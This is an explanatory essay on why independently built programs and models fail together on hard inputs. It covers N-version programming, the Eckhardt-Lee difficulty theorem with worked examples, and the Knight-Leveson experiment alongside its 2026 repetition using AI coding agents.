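# Why independently built systems fail on the same hard and unusual inputs

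## What it means for separately built systems to fail together

Design diversity is the practice of building several systems separately for the same task, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to turn up in the others. Makers of airliners, railway signals and nuclear power stations use it. The same reasoning leads a patient with a worrying diagnosis to see a second doctor, or a bookkeeper to ask a colleague to redo a long sum. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, trace the idea to the old belief that two heads are better than one.

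Adding a second system helps only to the extent that it fails on different inputs from the first. Separately written programs fail on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance, and so do machine-learning models from separate companies. This can happen even when the builders never meet, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

### From spare parts to spare programs

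Engineers first used redundancy, meaning more components than a task needs, to protect against wear. If one pump seizes up, a second can take over, and two pumps rarely seize up in the same minute. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, note that hardware designers assumed that components shared no design faults and deteriorated independently. This assumption did not always hold, even for hardware. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

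Each program failure comes from a mistake somebody made in specifying, designing or writing the program, since programs do not wear out. A copy contains the same mistake, so an input that makes one copy fail will make the other fail too. Protecting against such mistakes therefore requires a different program.

In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which N separate teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other. All the programs run on every input, and a voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority output. With three programs, if one is wrong, the other two can outvote it.

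Systems can be combined in ways other than voting. In a reactor protection system, two programs may each be able to order a shutdown, so an emergency goes unanswered only if both miss it. Knight and Leveson report that two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310's wings, and that a large enough disagreement between them disconnected the system. The crew could then land using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran pairs of programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever a pair disagreed. Some designers go further and use backups that work on different physical principles. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives the example of a nuclear plant with shutdown rods, boron in the cooling water and a concrete containment.

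Doubts about cost and effectiveness limited the use of diverse software. AI coding agents, which generate whole programs from a written specification, have lowered the cost. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) points out that producing many versions is now easier than recruiting separate human teams, and that this makes the old question about shared defects relevant again.

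### What multiplication would buy

Suppose a plant's protection program fails on one emergency in a thousand, and a second team writes another that is equally reliable. If their failures are independent, both programs will fail on the same emergency one time in a million. A third such program lowers the figure to one in a billion, provided that any one of the three can shut the plant down. Majority voting helps less, because it fails whenever at least two of the three programs are wrong, which happens in about three emergencies in a million.

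Testing alone cannot easily establish figures like these. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an engineer needs about 4,600 test emergencies without a single failure to be 99% confident that a program fails no more than once in a thousand. The original requirement for the main software protection system at the Sizewell B reactor in England was one in ten thousand, which would take about 46,000 tests. One in a million would take about 4.6 million. An engineer might be tempted to test two programs on 4,600 cases each, multiply their failure rates, and claim one in a million. This short cut is more tempting when the target is stricter. Engineers usually read the regulators' rule on catastrophic failures of an airliner's flight controls as a limit of one in a billion per hour of flight, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

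Some advocates of the method also expected it to save money. Avizienis suggested that versions built without the usual checking and testing might together form a highly reliable system. Knight and Leveson cite a proposal to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

These hopes rest on different assumptions, which Bishop separates. One, fairly weak, is that teams working apart will make different mistakes, so their versions will fail together less often than copies would. That is enough to make a second version worth something. A much stronger assumption is that the versions fail independently, so that one may multiply their failure probabilities. The one-in-a-million figure requires this stronger assumption, which Knight and Leveson tested and rejected in 1986.

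### Versions, inputs and failures

A *version* is one of several systems that separate builders have made for the same task. It may be a student's program, a speech recogniser that a company sells, or a model that sorts job applications. A version *fails* on an input, such as a radar reading, a recording or a candidate, when it does not do what the task requires.

A program fails when it gives a wrong answer, crashes, or gives no answer. Knight and Leveson defended this definition against a critic who held that a voting system fails only when several versions produce similar wrong outputs at once. They replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that if giving no answer counted as success, anyone could make a program as reliable as they liked by having it abort on every run.

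An ordinary program that fails on an input once will fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault. Its failures are still described with probabilities because nobody knows which input will arrive next. The *usage distribution*, written Q, gives the probability of each input in actual use, and a version's failure rate is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. The rate therefore depends on the setting as well as the version, so a program that is dependable in one power station may do badly in another where different situations arise.

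A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not they make the same underlying mistake or give the same wrong output. In a majority vote among three versions, two identical wrong answers outvote a right one, and two different wrong answers leave no majority, so the system fails either way. A *systemic failure* is an input, or a person, on which every version in a given set fails. The set has to be stated because the failure is no longer systemic if a version that gets the input right is added to it.

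Two versions fail *independently* if the probability that both fail on an input drawn from Q equals the product of their separate failure rates. In other words, learning that one version has failed doesn't change how likely the other is to fail. The product of the failure rates is useful even when nobody believes the versions are independent. It gives the *independence baseline*, the rate of coincident failure to expect if each version failed at its own average rate with no link to the others. Researchers can compare the coincident failures they observe with this baseline.

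### Independent builders, dependent failures

People in this field have long used "independent" to describe both the teams that build systems and the failures of those systems. According to Littlewood and colleagues, early practitioners mainly meant that the teams did not communicate, and seem to have assumed that the failures would therefore be statistically independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, describe several steps between developing programs separately and having them fail on different inputs. A project manager can keep the teams apart or make them use different programming languages. The teams may then write programs that look different inside. Those programs may contain different faults, and the faults may, with luck, cause failures on different inputs. Differences between the programs protect nobody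 unless they lead to this last step, and the manager controls only the first. Eckhardt and Lee likewise warn that independent versions, meaning versions where the choice of one has no influence on the choice of another, do not necessarily fail independently.

People who calculated mathematical tables by hand knew this problem long before software existed. In *The Calculating Engine* (1834), an article on Charles Babbage's calculating machines, Dionysius Lardner described two ways the same error turned up in more than one place. In the first, compilers copied from one another, so six errors in a table of logarithms printed at Gouda in 1628 reappeared in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, in others from Paris, Berlin and Florence, and in a set printed in Chinese characters. In the second, two people separately calculated the position of the star χ Cephei for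 the Astronomical Society's catalogue and got the same wrong figure. An astronomer named Baily, who suspected a mistake, repeated the calculation and got the same wrong figure himself, finding the error only on his second attempt.

The compilers of the logarithm tables were not independent at all, while the star catalogue's calculators worked independently and their failures still coincided. We can't tell from a single star how often this happens, but it does show that keeping people apart is not enough to prevent it. Lardner likewise concluded that separate calculation could not guarantee accuracy.

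Keeping people apart also restricts conversations that help prevent mistakes in the requirements. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because separation would have limited such conversations between the software engineers and the system engineers.

### Ten candidates and three employers

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Ten excellent candidates apply to the same three companies, and each company wrongly rejects two of the ten, an error rate of 20%. The companies may all reject the same two people, or each may reject a different two.

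| | All reject the same two | Each rejects a different two |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each company | 20% | 20% |
| Candidates with no offer | 2 | 0 |
| Candidates with two offers | 0 | 6 |
| Candidates with three offers | 8 | 4 |

An auditor who looked at one company at a time would find no difference between the two cases. The difference is large for the candidates, because a first job offer is usually worth far more than a second or third. Toups and colleagues make the same argument about redress. Someone whom one bank or doctor has failed can go to another, unless all of them have failed that person.

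Independent mistakes would put the share of good candidates rejected by all three companies between the values in the columns. If each company independently rejected a fifth of good candidates, all three would reject a given one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. When all three reject the same two people, the rate is 20%, twenty-five times as high. When they reject different people, the rate is zero, which is lower than under independence because their mistakes don't overlap.

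Now suppose the companies decided by majority vote. In the second case, the vote would get all ten candidates right. In the first, it would reject the same two people as any single company, so the second and third opinions would add nothing.

The example also shows that how many versions must fail to cause a bad outcome depends on what the versions are for. A candidate needs one acceptance, so only a systemic failure leaves them without a job, but a majority vote among three versions goes wrong when two of them fail.

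### Hard, rare and costly inputs

The ten candidates were equally good, and each counted the same. Real inputs differ in at least three ways that affect how much a backup helps. People tend to conflate these differences under the word "tail", which statisticians use for the thin end of a distribution.

The *hard tail* contains the inputs on which a large share of all the versions that might have been built would fail. The *rare tail* contains the inputs with low probability under Q. The *costly tail* contains the inputs on which a failure does the most damage.

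An input can be hard to handle, rare, or harmful to get wrong without being all three. Surnames are hard for spelling checkers, which often mark unfamiliar ones as mistakes, but they occur in nearly every letter and the user can dismiss the error with one click. A bank transfer of ten million euros is rare and an error would be expensive, but it is no harder to process than a transfer of ten euros because the steps are the same. The date 29 February is both rare and hard, since it comes up on one day in 1,461 and programmers have often mishandled it. The harm from an error on that date depends on the program, and can range from the nuisance of a missed birthday greeting to a death from a missed dose of medicine.

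When inputs consist of many measurements, almost every exact combination is rare, including thousands that differ only trivially from one another. By "a rare input" people usually mean a rare *kind* of input, and someone has to decide which inputs count as the same kind.

An ordinary failure rate depends on how often each input occurs but not on how serious a failure on it would be. Reliability engineers correct for this by setting stricter targets where failures would be more serious. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce a table by the software engineer John Musa in which a program whose failures cost ten dollars each may fail every ten hours, while one whose failures would kill hundreds of people may fail once in 114,000 years. Rates of coincident failure have the same limitation. Two pairs of reactor protection programs might each fail together on one demand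 in ten thousand, but a pair that missed the loss of cooling water would be more dangerous than one that missed only false alarms.

Failures may be most strongly linked where they matter most. Emergencies are rare, and builders have little practice with what they seldom see, so the inputs a backup exists to handle may cause both it and the main system to fail. But the link may be weaker, because builders do not spread their effort evenly. The RIT slides advise them to concentrate on the operations that people use most and on those that are most critical, so every team may have checked the inputs that worry them all.

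## How uneven difficulty makes independent systems fail together

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee, two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, worked out how often separately written programs would fail together if their programmers had no influence on one another. They found that when some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The excess equals the variance of the difficulty across inputs, so the failures are independent only if all inputs are equally hard.

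### The difficulty function

If thousands of teams each wrote a program for the same task without any contact, there would be many inputs on which no program failed, and others on which a tenth of them, or more than half, did. The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the proportion of programs that fail on input x. This is also the probability that a program picked at random from all those that teams might have built fails on x. Eckhardt and Lee called it the intensity of coincident errors. The programs can be those written by a real group of programmers, or the imaginary set that would result if the same project were run many times.

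Littlewood and colleagues give a miniature example with five possible inputs and only four programs that a team could write. The chance that a team writes program 1 is 10%, program 2 is 20%, program 3 is 40% and program 4 is 30%.

| Input | Share of use | Programs that fail on it | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2 and 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.7 |
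| 5 | 0.05% | 4 | 0.3 |

The difficulty of an input, θ, is the chance that a team writes a program that fails on it. Programs 1, 2 and 3 fail on input 4, so its difficulty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.7. These chances depend on how the teams work. If a new way of working made program 4 more common, input 4 would become easier even though the input itself hadn't changed. So θ measures difficulty for a particular population of teams, and we can't tell from a high value alone whether the failures come from the input or from habits the teams share.

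Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive independently from a fixed usage distribution and that each version is a separate random draw from the same population.

Treating systems as separate random draws assumes more separation than real teams have. Real teams read the same specification, and a manager who finds a mistake in it will send them all the same correction. Littlewood and colleagues remark that supporters of design diversity might regard complete separation as an unattainable ideal. Even complete separation would not make the systems' failures independent.

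### Two versions and an unknown input

On any single input x, two versions built by separate teams fail independently. Each fails with probability θ(x), so the probability that both fail is θ(x)².

A single version fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty across all inputs, weighted by the usage distribution Q. The independence baseline for two versions is this average squared, (E[θ])². But the probability that both fail is E[θ²], the average of θ(x)² under the same weighting.

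The order matters. The average of some squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and the difference between them is the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance measures how widely θ is spread around its average. It is never negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value on every input that occurs in use. Two versions therefore fail independently, on average, only if all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They also pointed out that anyone who multiplies failure rates is assuming equal difficulty, knowingly or not.

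The *difficulty-adjusted baseline*, E[θ²], is the rate at which we expect two versions to fail together if they fail independently on each input but inputs differ in difficulty.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the result with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails with probability 0.25. The probability is 0.16 under the first condition and 0.36 under the second, which averages to 0.26. The average exceeds 0.25 because the second condition raises the chance of two tails by 0.11, while the first lowers it by only 0.09.

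### A worked example

The coins differ only slightly between conditions. Suppose instead that 99% of a system's inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and the other 1% are hard, with θ = 0.4. The three quantities are then:

- E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.00499
- E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.00160
- (E[θ])² = 0.00499² = 0.0000249

A single version fails on about 0.5% of inputs, and both versions fail on 0.16%, or about one input in 625. An engineer who assumed the failures were independent and multiplied the two rates would expect a joint failure on about one input in 40,000, which is too low by a factor of about 64.

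The expected numbers for a million inputs show where the joint failures come from.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A single version fails | 990 | 4,000 | 4,990 |
| Both versions fail | 1 | 1,600 | 1,601 |

Over 99.9% of the joint failures fall on the hard 1% of inputs, even though the easy inputs cause a fifth of a single version's failures. Adding a second version as a backup, so that the system works whenever either version does, would therefore eliminate nearly every failure on the easy inputs but only 60% of those on the hard ones.

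Zinky and Etkin (1997) describe the same pattern in *The effects of infrequent but difficult input conditions on N-version programming*. Adding versions quickly reduces failures on common, simple inputs, but only slightly reduces failures on infrequent, difficult ones.

### What one failure implies about the input

Suppose the first version has just failed and nobody has looked at the input yet. Before the failure, the odds that the input was hard were 1 to 99. A version is 400 times as likely to fail on a hard input as on an easy one, so the odds are now 400 to 99, a probability of about 0.8. The second version will fail with probability 0.4 if the input is hard and almost never if it is easy, so its chance of failing is now about 0.32, up from 0.005.

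The same thing happens with doctors. If a patient's first doctor gets the diagnosis wrong, the condition is probably harder than average to diagnose, so a second doctor is more likely than usual to get it wrong too.

For any difficulty function, a failure changes the probability of each input from Q(x) to Q(x) × θ(x) / E[θ]. Inputs harder than average become more probable, and inputs easier than average become less so. The chance that the second version fails, given that the first has failed, is the average difficulty under these new probabilities:

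P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ²] / E[θ] = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

A success has the opposite effect, though usually a small one. In the worked example, if the first version gets the input right, the chance that the input is hard falls from 1% to 0.6%, and the second version's chance of failing falls from 0.5% to 0.34%. If both versions fail, the input is almost certainly hard, and a third version would have a 40% chance of failing.

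The first version's failure is informative only because the engineer does not know what kind of input the versions received. It does not cause the second version to fail. An engineer who already knew that the input was hard would put the second version's chance of failing at 0.4 both before and after seeing the first one fail.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) showed that inputs and programs play matching roles in this theory. Some programs fail on many inputs, just as some inputs are hard for most programs. If a program of unknown quality fails on one input, it is probably worse than average and so more likely to fail on the next.

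### Rare failures can still be dependent

Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs need not fail independently, even if they rarely fail. The average difficulty of the inputs determines how often one version fails, but the dependence between versions comes from how much the difficulty varies from input to input.

If the system in the worked example received only hard inputs, it would be very unreliable, but its versions would fail independently. Each version would fail on 40% of inputs and both would fail on 16%, which is the product of their failure rates. When 99% of inputs are easy, the same versions fail together 64 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The degree of dependence therefore changes with the usage distribution, even when the versions stay the same.

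Eckhardt and Lee also give an example in which every input is fairly easy. On about 99% of inputs, no program fails, and even on the hardest inputs only a tenth of programs fail. A single program fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.04 inputs per million, but Eckhardt and Lee's figures give 6 per million, roughly 145 times as many.

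The ratio of joint failures to the independence baseline is 1 + Var(θ) / (E[θ])². If the builders reduced the difficulty of every input tenfold, joint failures and the baseline would both fall a hundredfold, so the ratio would stay the same. The ratio can change if they reduce the difficulty of only some inputs. In the worked example, removing every failure on the easy inputs would raise the ratio from 64 to 100 and leave joint failures almost unchanged, at 1,600 per million. Reducing the difficulty of only the hard inputs tenfold would lower the ratio to about 9 and joint failures to 17 per million.

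The ratio should therefore be read together with the joint failure rate. The ratio can rise because the versions have become more reliable on inputs where they already rarely failed together.

### Two methods with different hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee drew both versions from one population. A manager can try to create two populations by making the teams use different programming languages, design techniques or ways of testing. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to this case. An input now has two difficulties, θA(x) for versions that teams build by method A and θB(x) for versions that they build by method B. On a single input the versions are still independent, so both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives:

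P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are harder than average for one method tend to be harder than average for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two versions can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

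Suppose method A produces versions like those in the worked example, with θA = 0.4 on 1% of inputs and 0.001 on the rest. Method B has the same two levels of difficulty, but a different 1% of inputs is hard for it. A version from either method fails on 4,990 inputs per million.

Now 20,000 inputs per million are hard for one method and easy for the other. Both versions fail on such an input with probability 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.0004, which gives 8 joint failures. The remaining 980,000 inputs add about one more. The total of about 9 is lower than the independence baseline of 25, and much lower than the 1,601 for two versions from method A.

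This benefit disappears quickly if the methods have some of their hard inputs in common.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failures per million | Ratio to the independence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 25 | 1 |
| 50% | 805 | 32 |
| 100% | 1,601 | 64 |

Chance alone would produce an overlap of 1%, since 1% of all inputs are hard for B. With any larger overlap, the covariance is positive. A method that avoids half of the other's hard inputs halves the joint failures, which is worthwhile, but the joint failure rate is still 32 times the product of the two systems' failure rates.

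Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in the results of Knight and Leveson's experiment, and a negative one in an experiment where researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived. Finding it took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, more than any ordinary project would have. They conclude that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

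They also warn against choosing a second method only because it is different. Suppose that versions from a third method, C, fail on half of A's hard inputs and on nine-tenths of some other group of inputs. C's worst inputs differ from A's, but C fails so often on A's hard inputs that an A version and a C version would both fail on about 0.2% of inputs, compared with 0.16% for two A versions.

If the difficulty is constant for one of the methods, the covariance is zero and the versions fail independently, however uneven the other method's difficulty is. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) uses this result to study a nuclear reactor's protection system with two channels, one of which contained software. Some emergencies were harder for the hardware because they required more equipment to work. The engineers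 could sort the emergencies into fewer than twenty types and estimate how often the hardware would fail on each type, but for the software they had only an overall failure rate.

Bishop and colleagues dealt with this gap by assuming the worst. They assigned as many of the software's failures as possible to the type of emergency on which the other channel's hardware was weakest, then to the next weakest type, and so on until they had accounted for the software's entire failure rate. This gives an upper limit on joint failures without requiring knowledge of the software's difficulty function. The method assumes that all emergencies of one type are equally hard, and the true figure could exceed the limit if they are not.

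### Averages and actual pairs

These formulas give the average over all pairs of versions that teams might have built. A project builds only one pair, which may be far from the average. The five-input example is small enough to list every possibility.

| Pair that the two teams write | Chance | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program 4 and any other program | 42% | 0 |
| Program 4 twice | 9% | 0.05% |
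| Program 1 and either program 2 or program 3 | 12% | 0.45% |
| Program 1 twice | 1% | 0.55% |
| Only programs 2 and 3, in any combination | 36% | 0.85% |

The average joint failure rate is 0.37%, about 110 times the independence baseline, even if the two teams writing the programs have never met. Yet 42% of the possible pairs never fail together, because program 4 fails only on input 5 and no other program fails there. In another 36%, the second program doesn't help, because programs 2 and 3 fail on exactly the same inputs.

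Finding a pair of systems that never fail together does not disprove the theorem. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to getting two heads from two coin tosses, which doesn't prove the coin is biased.

Constant difficulty does not guarantee that an actual pair is independent either. Suppose that half of all teams write a program that fails on every odd number, the other half write one that fails on every even number, and both kinds of number are equally common. The difficulty is 0.5 for every number, and the average joint failure rate is 25%, just as under independence. But the rate for any actual pair is either 50%, if the teams write the same program, or zero, if they write different ones. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, use the phrase "independence on average" to make this distinction.

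The theorem is most useful before anyone has built the versions, when the average is the best available forecast. That average does not justify multiplying the versions' failure rates to estimate how often they fail together. Once a pair exists, Littlewood and colleagues say, engineers have to measure that pair's reliability.

### A difficulty function measured from thousands of programs

Running one program on an input shows only whether that program fails on that input. To estimate θ(x), a researcher needs many programs written for the same task, and industrial projects do not produce enough.

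Bishop and Strigini show that partial knowledge can still help to limit a pair's average joint failure rate, which cannot exceed the single-version rate multiplied by the highest value of θ. That value cannot exceed the probability that a version contains any fault. If only one version in twenty were faulty, adding a second version would cut the average failure rate by a factor of at least twenty. They caution that methods for estimating the probability of a fault are immature, and least reliable when engineers expect few faults.

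Meine van der Meulen, a researcher at City University in London, wanted to see what a real difficulty function looked like. As van der Meulen (2008) recounts in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, the study needed programs that aimed at the same output. Chess programs seemed too complicated to analyse, and programs that played rock, paper, scissors differed in strategy. Van der Meulen settled on the Online Judge, a University of Valladolid website that sets programming problems and automatically marks solutions from anyone. By May 2004 people had submitted about 2.5 million programs for some 1,500 problems. Most of the programmers who gave their age were between 18 and 25.

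Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen (2004), in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, analysed over six thousand programs for one fairly simple problem. They recorded which inputs each program failed on and combined these records to estimate the difficulty function, θ. Several different programs had identical records, usually because their programmers had made the same common mistake. Even so, the researchers found that θ was fairly flat, and that a second program would help almost as much as if the programs failed independently.

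Bishop and Strigini give figures for about 3,000 of the programs, all first submissions. The easiest input had a difficulty of 0.1012 and the hardest 0.2282, a ratio of about 2.25, compared with 400 in the worked example above. They also show that when the hardest input is k times as hard as the easiest, joint failures can be at most (k + 1)² / 4k times the independence baseline, whatever the usage distribution. For k = 2.25 this limit is 1.17, so on average two of these programs would fail together at most 17% more often than under independence. For k = 400 the limit is about 100.

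This result cannot be carried over to safety software, because the student programs were so unreliable. About a tenth of the first submissions failed even on the easiest input. When versions are this unreliable, their joint failures cannot far exceed the rate expected under independence. Two versions cannot both fail more often than one does, so joint failures are at most 1 / E[θ] times that rate. This limit is about 7 for versions that fail on 14% of inputs, and 100,000 for versions that fail on one input in 100,000.

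Van der Meulen's results across many problems fit this reasoning. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Among reliable programs, adding a second version reduced the rate of undetected failures about a hundredfold on average. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 inputs and their failures were independent, adding the second would reduce the rate 100,000-fold. The Online Judge programs were much smaller than industrial software, and nobody controlled how the programmers worked.

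In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) used the same collection to test whether different programming languages make different inputs hard. They examined 36,123 programs for one problem and then 89,402 programs for sixty problems, written in C, C++ and Pascal. Pairing programs in different languages gave only a small further benefit. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the most likely explanation is that inputs that are hard for people writing in one of these languages are usually hard for people writing in the others.

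## Two experiments on one program: students in 1986 and AI coding agents in 2026

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently, using programs much more reliable than those in the Online Judge studies. Students wrote 27 versions of one program. Each version was right on more than 99% of a million inputs, yet two or more failed on the same input about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Failures coincided again, mainly because more than a third of the programs apparently contained the same mistake about circles.

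### The launch interceptor problem

Both experiments used the same specification, for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points, each marking the position of a radar echo on a flat plane, and a set of limits such as lengths, areas and radii. It must work out from these whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor.

Most of the program's work is checking fifteen geometric conditions. One holds if two consecutive points are further apart than a given length, and another if three consecutive points do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. Others concern the area of the triangle that three points form, or the angle at the middle point. The program combines the fifteen true-or-false answers in pairs into a table of 225 entries, then reduces the table to a single decision. In total it produces 241 answers for each input, and Knight and Leveson recorded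 a failure if any answer was wrong.

Computers round real numbers, so two correct ways to calculate a distance may give results that differ in the last digit. In an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, such differences had looked like failures. Knight and Leveson tried to prevent this by giving the students a function that compares two numbers to six significant digits and telling them to use it for every comparison of real numbers.

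### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine wrote the programs in Pascal. They could consult textbooks or mathematicians but not each other. They sent questions by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, all the students received the answer.

Each student had fifteen sample inputs with the right answers. A program had to get 200 random inputs right before it could enter the experiment. Each program got a different set of 200, because a single set might have removed the same fault from all the programs that contained it. This test would miss a fault that affects 2% of inputs only about one time in 57, but it would miss one that affects 0.1% of inputs four times out of five. The experiment therefore measured the faults that remain after a reasonable amount of testing.

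Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million random inputs. They checked the answers against a "gold" program, which had already run on several million inputs in the earlier experiment. They treated each input as one unusual event on the radar and estimated that a million such events would take about twenty years to occur in service.

Six programs never failed. Twenty-three were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst was right on 99.03%. The students had estimated their programs' reliability at between 75% and 100%, and most estimates were too low.

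### The test of independence

At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. To find out how many such inputs independence would produce, Knight and Leveson started from the failure rate of each version, written p₁ to p₂₇. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is:

P₀ = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇)

The probability that exactly one fails is:

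P₁ = P₀ × [p₁ / (1 − p₁) + p₂ / (1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇ / (1 − p₂₇)]

What remains is the probability that two or more fail, P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over n inputs we should expect n × P_more coincident failures. The statistic z measures how far the observed number, K, lies above this expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (K − n × P_more) / √(n × P_more × (1 − P_more))

More than one version failed on K = 1,255 of the n = 1,000,000 tests, which gives z = 100.51. If the versions were independent, z would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time. The observed z implies that independent versions would have failed together on about 126 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the two experiments, puts the number at 127.

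Knight and Leveson's published counts also give a rough picture of the difficulty function, θ. The first two rows below follow from their other figures by subtraction.

| Versions that failed, out of 27 | Inputs | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 983,539 | 0 |
| 1 | 15,206 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 551 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 242 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 73 | 0.19 |
| 6 to 8 | 46 | 0.22 to 0.30 |

Under independence, three or more versions should have failed together on fewer than one input in the whole million. They did so on 704.

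These counts imply that an average pair of versions failed together on about 13 inputs per million, 36 times the 0.36 expected if every pair had been independent. The total of 1,255 is only ten times the expected number because it counts each input once, whether two versions failed on it or eight.

Every shared fault in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, although students at the same university might be expected to make the same mistakes because they share teachers and courses. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them.

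### Mistakes that several students made

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half involved two or more programs. Some of the unshared faults were ordinary slips. One student typed y[i] where the formula needed y[j], so the program used the wrong coordinate for one of three points. The program still passed the entry test, and the fault caused 1,297 failures in a million tests.

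The shared faults were generally more obscure. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, because between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes with the angle, so rounding can hide the difference. To six digits, angles of 180 and 179.96 degrees are 3.14159 and 3.14089 radians, but their cosines, −1 and −0.99999976, both round to −1.00000. A program that compares the cosines would treat three points as exactly in line when their path bends slightly.

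Another mistake involved points that really are in line. Suppose three echoes lie along a straight road at kilometres 1, 2 and 3. Seen from kilometre 1, the other two are in the same direction, so the angle between them is zero. Seen from kilometre 2, the other two are in opposite directions, so the angle is 180 degrees. More than one student checked only for an angle of zero and missed the case where the angle is measured at the middle point.

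These examples also show that programs with the same mistake can fail on different inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but more than one of them failed on the same input only eight times. The 180-degree mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their calculations differed. The first program also failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed.

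### Different mistakes that failed on the same inputs

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the programs' shared failures back to the faults that caused them. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent errors of logic. In others the errors were apparently different but still caused correlated failures. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that some special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution.

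The faults behind such failures were sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson write in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this puzzled them until they realised the faults were connected by the functions the programs were computing for the same input. For example, three radar echoes that lie almost in line may cause errors in one program's calculation of an angle and another's calculation of a circle. Fixing the angle routine in the first program would not fix the second. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, which examines twenty redundant programs, also traces coincident failures to both related and unrelated errors.

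This finding supports Eckhardt and Lee's decision to treat difficulty as a property of inputs, because a model based only on identical mistakes would leave out some of the coincident failures.

The regions of hard inputs also varied enormously in size. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes maps of the inputs on which some of these programs fail, which Knight and Paul Ammann made by varying two coordinates and holding the others fixed. The failures formed solid patches, and one patch was tens of billions of times larger in area than another. The experiment's radar coordinates ran from −40 to 40 in multiples of 0.1. On a grid this coarse, points coincide or line up exactly much more often than if the coordinates could take any value, so the choice of test data affected how often these special cases occurred.

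### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the published criticism came from Avizienis, the co-inventor of N-version programming, and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than any the critics had published. They also doubted that professionals would share fewer mistakes, since students' errors might well be more random. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, but their program's failures correlated with those of a program written by a Virginia student who had none.

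Shape of Code reports that later experiments with human programmers had much lower error rates, which suggests that using students raised the rate in 1986. This gives the critics some support, but Eckhardt and Lee's theory shows that a lower error rate would not make the failures independent.

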